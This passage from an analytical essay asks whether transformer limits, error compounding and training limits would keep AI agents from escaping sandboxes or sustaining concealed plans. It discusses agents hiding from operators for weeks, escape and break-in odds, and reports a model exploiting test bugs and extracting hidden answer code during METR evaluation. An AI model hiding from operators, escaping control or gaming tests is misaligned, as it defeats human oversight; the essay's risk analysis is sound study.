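In a single layer, the numbers at the position of the question do not yet contain the name Helen, so attention cannot pick out the sentence about her. The layer would have to bring over everybody's profession instead. Listing n people's professions, with n possibilities for each, takes n log₂ n bits. Each head can bring over only d + 1 numbers, of which d make up a weighted sum and one scales it. If all the heads together bring over too few bits, two different lists of professions will produce the same numbers at the question, and the answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

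For a hypothetical layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only if the prompt covers more than about 14,300 people. With twice as many people, the theorem guarantees errors on at least 18% of questions, averaged over all possible lists. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third.

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can retrieve Helen and the second can retrieve her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not hold for several layers, though they suspect that the weakness remains. They also note that the proof hardly depends on composition, since a single layer could not even look up Einstein's birthplace in a long list of birthplaces if the answer has to appear at the last token. All current language models have many layers, so the theorem does not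 apply to them.

A written step also solves the problem, since the model can write "John's mother is Helen" before it looks for her profession. Peng and colleagues prove that one layer needs on the order of √(n/Hdp) written steps to apply a function repeatedly, but the number of applications in their proof grows at the same rate. The number of written steps required is therefore roughly proportional to the number of applications, as it would be for a person working on paper.

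Peng and colleagues show that, if certain unproved conjectures about memory are true, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot reliably evaluate a large logic circuit in one pass, or decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one situation to another. They describe such results as "mere warnings" and connect them to the trouble that models had at the time with multiplying long numbers. This connection is weaker than it looks, because multiplication is in TC⁰. One pass can evaluate the particular circuit for multiplication even if it cannot evaluate circuits in general.

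### Counting operations per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a simpler argument and apply it directly to agents. They estimate that for an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a model's core operation takes about N²d calculations, however hard the question is. When they gave a small Llama model inputs of 17 tokens, it always performed 109,243,372,873 calculations. They argue that if a task requires more calculations than the model performs, the answer will be wrong, or right only by accident. They conclude that a model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks whose required calculations grow like n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N, and that one agent cannot check another's work on such tasks.

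Some tasks need more computation than a single pass provides. But N²d measures the computation in only one pass, and a model makes a pass for every token it writes. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of k tokens. The number of strings grows exponentially with k, but so do the length of the answer and the number of passes.

Another example, matrix multiplication, fits within the number of calculations available in a single pass. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the standard method takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to contain their 20,000 entries, so N² alone is at least 400 million. The model may still get the answer wrong, but not because it can do too few calculations.

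Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition they have yet to analyse rigorously. One of their reasons is that each step still performs the same bounded amount of computation. But the proofs about chain of thought show that many bounded steps can together solve problems that one step cannot, and Le and colleagues show that adding steps keeps extending what a model can solve. Their other reason is that models may spend too few tokens on reasoning for many complex tasks. This is a constraint in practice, but developers choose the token budget, and it does not follow from the architecture. Sikka and Sikka also cite the failure of reasoning models on long puzzles, which is covered in "Whether errors add up over long tasks".

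Calling a program removes most of the remaining limits. Sikka and Sikka calculate that an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to check that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. A standard algorithm can do this in a few hundred million steps, which takes a laptop seconds, and the agent only needs to write or find the program. With a few hundred cities this algorithm would fail too, but for any user on any computer. Sikka and Sikka also write that several models together can "obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention composite systems as a possible remedy. Their conclusion about agents therefore holds only for those without the tools that agents normally have.

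### Agents with memory and tools

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a fixed set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, and with the right rules it can compute anything that any computer can. A system is computationally universal if it can simulate every Turing machine.

A language model with external memory can be universal because the model can serve as the rules of a Turing machine and the memory as its tape. At each step, the software gives the model the current state and one symbol from the tape, and the model outputs the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A single pass is enough for this because it is no harder than looking up an entry in a small table. The software repeats the step as often as necessary.

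Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that the memory makes a difference. A single transformer with fixed precision and inputs of unlimited length is not universal, even with a chain of thought, and it cannot do exact arithmetic on some inputs. As the text gets longer, rounding makes the numbers that mark token positions repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero. Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one earlier token shrinks almost in proportion to the length of the text, so the model cannot stay confident about an answer that depends on that token. Merrill and Sabharwal's more favourable result assumes that precision grows with the length of the text.

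Qiao and colleagues then add a memory and simple tools, and run the model in a loop. They prove that for every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that computes the same thing. In the swapping task, the agent can keep the current order in a file. It reads one swap at a time, updates the file and discards the rest of the text, so no pass has a long input. In practice, it would do better to write a short program that applies all the swaps.

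Universality is a weaker property than it sounds, since even a simple processor from the 1970s would be universal if it had unlimited memory. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each Turing machine, but not that a particular trained model will find the right program or carry out every step correctly. It does rule out the claim that agents built on transformers are in principle unable to compute some things that other computers can.

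### What training finds

The gap between possible and trained weights also affects the results on chain of thought. A proof that some transformer can follow any number of swaps does not show that training will produce it. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study what a model can learn from short examples and then apply to longer ones, using an idealised account of training that favours simple solutions. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking token positions, a model can reliably extend a chain of thought to longer inputs only if the problem is in TC⁰. By this standard, written reasoning adds much less than the earlier theorems suggest. A model that learned the swapping task from lists of 100 swaps might fail on lists of 1,000, even if it writes down the order after each swap.

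They identify two obstacles: the model has trouble copying long strings exactly and finding the latest value of something the text mentions many times. To address the copying problem, they give each position its own label, which they call a signpost token. In the swapping task, each swap would have a different label, which the model would repeat next to the order it writes. The model can then find its place by matching labels instead of counting.

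For the other problem, the model records each change ("from A to B") instead of only the new value. It can then work out the current value by counting the changes in each direction. With both remedies and a vocabulary that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those it was trained on. In experiments on rearrangements, logical formulas and whether a string has an even number of ones, networks trained from scratch failed on longer inputs in the ordinary format and did better in the new one. Prompts that used the new formats also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

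So this barrier depends on how the model writes its reasoning, which developers can change without a new architecture. The training data also matter. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers learn a general method for deciding which points in a network are connected, but only when trained on the right data. An agent can also avoid the problem by running a program, because a program that applies 100 swaps correctly will also apply a million correctly.

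A doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes the strongest claim of this type. Guo claims that accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth of reasoning, and that this depth depends only on a model's layers and width and cannot be changed by further training. Across 12 architectures, Guo puts the depth at between 19 and 31. If this limit applied to written reasoning in general, it would conflict with the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can continue for as many written steps as a problem needs, so it must depend on further assumptions or on how models actually learn. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform pure reasoning models on software tasks, so the limit would not apply to agents in any case.

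### Limits that apply to every computer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proposes five limits that scaling cannot remove. Only some of them concern the transformer.

| Proposed limit | Main reason given | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | Some questions have no general method of solution, and a finite model cannot store everything | Any computer program |
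| Context compression (poor use of long inputs) | Too few long texts in training, position markers that blur, attention spread over too many tokens | Partly the design, partly the training |
| Reasoning degradation | Training rewards likely text, not valid inference | The training objective |
| Retrieval fragility | Limited room for retrieved documents, and errors in ranking them | The search system around the model |
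| Multimodal misalignment | Text dominates training at the expense of images | Models that combine text and images |

The impossibility proofs mostly concern hallucination. One uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in logic. It numbers all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. But the proof defines the "correct" answers specifically to produce this result, so it does not show that any model must make mistakes about a subject fixed in advance, such as adding whole numbers.

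The proof of a stronger version, in which every model is wrong infinitely often, contains a small mistake. It assigns input number k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one input. A different assignment would fix the proof.

Another proof, by Mohsin and colleagues, uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in all cases, so a language model cannot either. Their proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time, but a model that may also answer "I don't know" need not make any false statement. They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, a limit that applies equally to libraries and brains.

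Mohsin and colleagues note that these proofs do not depend on architecture. Because the proofs are so general, they give no reason to think that language models are safe. The halting problem also applies to computer worms, which have spread across the internet since the 1980s. The paper offers partial remedies for the remaining four limits, such as training on gradually longer texts and using different forms of attention, so these look more like engineering problems than permanent limits.

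### From the theorems to escape

All these theorems are about worst cases. A transformer "cannot" solve the swapping task in one pass if, whatever its weights, it gets some list wrong, and that list may be longer than any real prompt. An agent trying to get out of a sandbox only has to get out of one particular system of finite size. It may be able to try several times, and it can write notes and run programs between attempts.

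A temporary failure is also easy to mistake for an architectural limit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and connects it to low scores on hard mathematics benchmarks, including Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where the best model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 29.2%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The theorems did not rule this out, because they don't apply to long written reasoning or to problems of a fixed size. The survey also lists adding long numbers among the things that a fixed-depth transformer cannot do in one pass, but addition is in TC⁰, so the bound does not exclude it.

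People have similar limits. Hardly anyone could look at a list of 1,000 swaps and immediately give the final order, but almost anyone could work it out with pencil and paper. The halting problem, limited storage and tasks that need exponentially many steps constrain people and ordinary computers just as much as they constrain language models. People can still break into computer networks, so these shared limits don't show that language models can't. The TC⁰ bound is specific to transformers and other networks that do a fixed number of parallel steps, and it limits a transformer only when it has to answer in one pass.

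To support step 2 of the argument from architectural limits, a theorem would have to cover an agent with memory and tools, on tasks of realistic size. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a general theorem exists. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which is the halting problem. So no method can tell for every agent whether it will run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, a method exists in principle, but Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is then among the hardest that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Solving it would probably take time that grows exponentially with the size of the agent.

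It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent cannot do a particular kind of harm. If an agent's software really limits it to using a calculator, the agent cannot send commands to other machines. But this limit exists only because of the tools the operators chose, and it ends when they add a web browser.

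## Whether errors add up over long tasks

Written reasoning and tools extend what an agent can do by letting it take more steps, but it can make a mistake at each one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that these mistakes accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. If he is right, no agent that runs on a language model could carry out a long plan.

### LeCun's argument

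Let *e* be the probability that the next token a model writes takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If *e* is the same for every token, and the model can never get back once it has gone wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The same formula works for larger steps, such as the commands an agent gives.

| Steps | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate | 0.01% error rate |
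|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

To make tasks ten times longer at the same success rate, developers have to cut the error rate to a tenth. That looks like a lot of work for the gain, since the last errors are usually the hardest to remove. In September 2025, the news site PPC Land reported a New York seminar in which LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still argued that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning models that write one token at a time.

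The formula assumes that errors are independent. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that this is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired, but the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from a corrected one. An agent can also run its program, read the error message and fix the bug.

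Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but immediately catches and fixes 99% of those errors. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps is about 90%, compared with 0.004% without correction. This only postpones the decline, because over 10,000 steps the chance falls to about 37%.

The decline levels off if the agent can also repair old mistakes. Suppose that when its work contains an error, it has a 10% chance of repairing it at each step. In the long run, its work will be correct a fraction *r*/(*r* + *e*) of the time, where *r* is the chance of repair and *e* is the chance of a new error at each step. If *e* is 1%, that is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, however long the task lasts. For this reason, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) treats LeCun's algebra as correct and examines whether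 real systems behave as his formula assumes.

The formula is not specific to transformers, or even to computers. People also work one step at a time and make mistakes, yet they finish projects with many thousands of steps because they check their work. A model's error rate and the chance of correcting an error depend on training and the tools around the model, so the formula alone does not establish an architectural limit.

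### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that models fail on long tasks comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. It tested five reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to write out solutions to four puzzles, without tools:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
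- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, its reasoning hardly ever contained a correct solution. In River Crossing it failed with three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to reason less, even though most were well below their token limit (64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models). Giving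 them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

These results fit LeCun's formula badly, though they are often taken as a case of errors adding up. At a constant error rate, a model that gets through 31 moves 95% of the time would get through 255 moves 66% of the time, rather than almost never. The number of steps was also a poor guide to where the model would fail. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it managed only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training.

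*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to that paper, argues that the test was at fault. Its human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that models stopped listing moves because the full list would have been too long, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat for three people, so the test penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles. The reply adds that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. Models did well on Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves.

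Including unsolvable puzzles was a mistake, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, where a solution exists. The length limit doesn't explain the whole collapse either. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,500 tokens, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would fit into 64,000. The list alone would exceed the limit only from 13 disks, although a model that also works through the moves in its reasoning would reach the limit sooner. So the models were bad at writing out long solutions move by move. This matters less than it seems for an agent, because it can write a program to generate the moves.

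### Carrying out a known plan

A model that fails a long puzzle may have chosen a bad plan or made mistakes in carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. Each model received a list that assigned a number to each word. At every turn it got some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

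Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. The formula explains why. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% the figure is 693, so a gain that would hardly show on a short test lets a model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

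But accuracy fell as the task went on, only partly because the text grew longer. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. So the errors were not independent, and this made results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

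Another way to keep errors from adding up is to hide earlier ones from the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) returned to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, used a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call included the strategy and the current position but not the earlier moves. For every move, the system collected several answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

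Voting works so well because it reduces the error rate exponentially. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, and in the worst case all wrong votes agree. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)ᵏ).

If 1% of votes are wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million. The system would finish all 1,048,575 moves 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99%. The number of votes per step therefore needs to grow only very slowly with the length of the task, which largely offsets the exponential decline in LeCun's formula.

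The votes were not fully independent. A few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake there. MAKER reduced this by discarding answers with warning signs, such as unusual length or the wrong format. The method needs a task that splits into small steps and a known strategy. It also needs a model that usually gets each step right, because if most votes are wrong, voting makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

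### METR's time horizon

Most long projects do not split so neatly. Each bug fix in a complex program, for instance, can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to measure how well agents do this kind of work, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It then runs an agent on all the tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert, so the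 horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
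| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

On this data, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered such forecasts much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

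METR published new measurements in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. In LeCun's formula, each doubling means that developers have halved the rate of fatal errors. The formula makes progress look hopeless only if such halvings are rare, and they have happened about three times a year.

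The trend in AI time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in human time can also be harder for models at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

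Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

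### The gap between 50% and 80%

Success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hourly risk of fatal error, although the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons at first seems to support LeCun. An agent that can do two days of work half the time can be trusted with only about three hours of it if it has to succeed four times out of five. In the table, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant risk would make it only about three times shorter. Under a constant risk, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, but METR estimates 17.4. The shape of METR's curve accounts for some of the difference.

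The likely reason is that failures cluster in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. An agent that always fails a task is missing something the task requires, and more attempts or votes are unlikely to supply it. On the tasks GPT-5 always completed, errors evidently did not add up to failure.

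METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview that far gives between three and four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how little work one could give that model and be nearly certain of success. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, so the ratio between them may stay about the same as both get longer.

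### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models can also be unreliable on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, put 544 such questions to 18 models. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants to show whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

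The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86%. The best model reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve something in every family of questions, so they usually had the ability but did not use it consistently. Chance would produce roughly this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right 89% of the time.

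These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that works by typing commands rarely has to interpret images. The exam also consists of single questions without tools, so it measures how often errors occur but not how often an agent would notice and fix them.

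### A plan that has to work for weeks

The success of a plan that lasts weeks depends mainly on the chance of an error that ends it. If that chance is 1% per day, the plan has an 81% chance of success over 21 days. At 5% per day, the chance of success falls to 34%, and at 10% it falls to 11%.

An agent that spends three weeks writing software can make hundreds of mistakes and still finish, because failed tests reveal them and it can go back and fix them. An agent that is hiding something from its operators has less room for error, because one suspicious command in a log may lead them to shut it down, possibly before it knows they have noticed. LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent is fairly realistic for this kind of task, so unreliability offers more protection against long concealment than the results on software tasks suggest.

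Models may also be worse at catching errors when they have no test to check their work against. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plan to evade people over several weeks would depend on many judgments that the model could not test, such as whom to deceive and when to wait.

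The protection is incomplete, however. An agent works faster than a person, so a plan that would take an expert three weeks might expose it to discovery for only a few days. The agent might also need only one success among many attempts ("How a proven limit would change the estimated risk"). The daily risk can also fall. Going from 5% to 1% requires a little over two halvings, which would take about ten months if fatal errors became rarer as fast as METR's horizons have grown. METR's tasks measure technical work, not concealment, so they cannot show whether fatal errors will become rarer that quickly.

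## Whether models can go beyond their training data

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail when a task requires something its model never learned. Many critics think this failure is unavoidable because they believe language models only recombine their training data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known label in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a model could not devise an escape method that nobody had ever described.

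### What would count as new

"Beyond the training data" can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| What is new | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who won last week's election | Ask about events after the training data end |
| A combination | Two known techniques that nobody has used together | Train on the parts and leave out certain pairings |
| A rule | A law that the data imply but never state | Hide part of a rule and choose it so that similar examples point to the wrong answer |
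| An idea | A concept that is missing from the literature | Pose a problem that experts have failed to solve, and let them examine the solution |

A web search or newer data can supply missing facts, so the disagreement is about whether models can produce new combinations, rules and ideas. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, accept that models extend patterns in their pretraining data but deny that they make truly novel inferences. The ability to produce new ideas is the hardest to test, because the training data include much of the web and experts disagree about what counts as new.

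### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model makes, so it can't reinforce a solution the model never finds. It might therefore only make a model better at producing answers that it could already produce occasionally.

Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

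pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is over 99%. Pass@k at large *k* therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so.

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average scores are then:

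| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained versions used. They concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

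When *k* is large, a model can also find the right answer by luck. The answers in AIME, an American school mathematics contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pattern also appeared in programming, where a random program practically never passes the tests.

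*What Broke & Why* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same view. It reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of the language model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that this kind of training lets the model solve essentially no problems that it could not already solve. One model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and the drop in pass@64 may reflect a single problem, since the two fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30.

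For factual knowledge, the sceptical view is probably right. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on trivia questions before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made facts already stored in the models easier to recall. This is to be expected, since rewarding correct answers cannot teach a model a fact it has no way of working out.

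### Abilities that the base model lacked

Other studies found that reinforcement learning does extend the range of problems a model can solve. In "ProRL" (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were larger where the base model had been weak, and they grew as training continued.

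In "RL Grokking Recipe", Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on families of programming problems that the starting model never solved. The reward stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost perfect accuracy, so a shorter experiment would have recorded a failure. The trained models also coped with new problems that recombined the skills they had learned, but they did badly on problems that required a fundamentally different approach.

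Both results help explain why studies disagree. Base models have already been trained on a huge amount of school mathematics and ordinary code, so on standard tests at least one of hundreds of attempts is usually correct, and further training adds little. Unusual puzzles leave more room for improvement, but they need longer training because the model has to succeed once by chance before the reward can reinforce anything.

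Developers can make that first success more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a target behaviour only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when the model was rewarded only for complete success. When it also got credit for partial progress, the rate rose to nearly 50%. A model with a 0.5% success rate would succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so the increase is weaker evidence of a new ability than it appears. A second result from the same paper is stronger evidence. When the model was rewarded for each correct step of a reasoning problem, it combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the ones in its training examples.

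*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordering the training problems in a curriculum often improves pass@k at both small and large *k*, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives less stable results at pass@256. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved early in pretraining, which improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. It concludes that whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities or only sharpens them depends on the training pipeline.

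Yue and colleagues identified a tendency of common training methods, but they did not establish a general limit. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. Distillation doesn't change the network's design, so the design cannot have kept those patterns out.

Even pure sharpening can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a break-in takes five steps in a row, and a model succeeds at each step 2% of the time. It would complete all five about three times in a billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model would complete all five 59% of the time, even though pass@k may show no new ability at any single step.

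### A rule that interpolation gets wrong

Researchers can hardly ever prove that a large model's training data contained nothing similar to a given answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, avoided this problem by training tiny transformers on artificial data. Gray tested whether a transformer can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples.

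The data are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change over time. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of ones appears among itself and its two neighbours, and otherwise becomes 0. There are eight possible patterns of three cells. Gray hid the result for one of them, so that the training never directly corrected the model's prediction for that pattern. If the hidden pattern is 111, the full rule looks like this:

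| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 (hidden) | 0 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

The three patterns most similar to 111 all give 0, which is the wrong answer for 111. Changing any single cell always flips the result, so the most similar patterns give the wrong answer whichever pattern is hidden. Gray proved that several standard interpolation methods must therefore fail, including any vote among the training examples that gives more weight to closer ones.

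The transformer had indirect evidence of the missing value because it predicted four time steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern led to wrong values for other cells in later steps, and training corrected those errors. After a short training run, only 8 of 80 models found the missing value. Gray then trained models longer on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 succeeded. An analysis of two of the successful networks showed that they computed the rule exactly.

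A second experiment used chains of two operations on whole numbers, with one pair of operations missing from the training data. Here the models were trained in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token. On the four pairs that Gray examined closely, the models got between 28% and 73% right, while the best interpolation method reached 18%. When the models could not write out the intermediate steps, their accuracy fell by roughly half or more on most pairs.

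Gray's networks had two layers, and the data were synthetic. The proof that interpolation fails covers only the odd-or-even rule, and not every run succeeded. Gray concludes from the experiment that a transformer can learn an unseen rule, but not that any large language model does so or that progress will continue.

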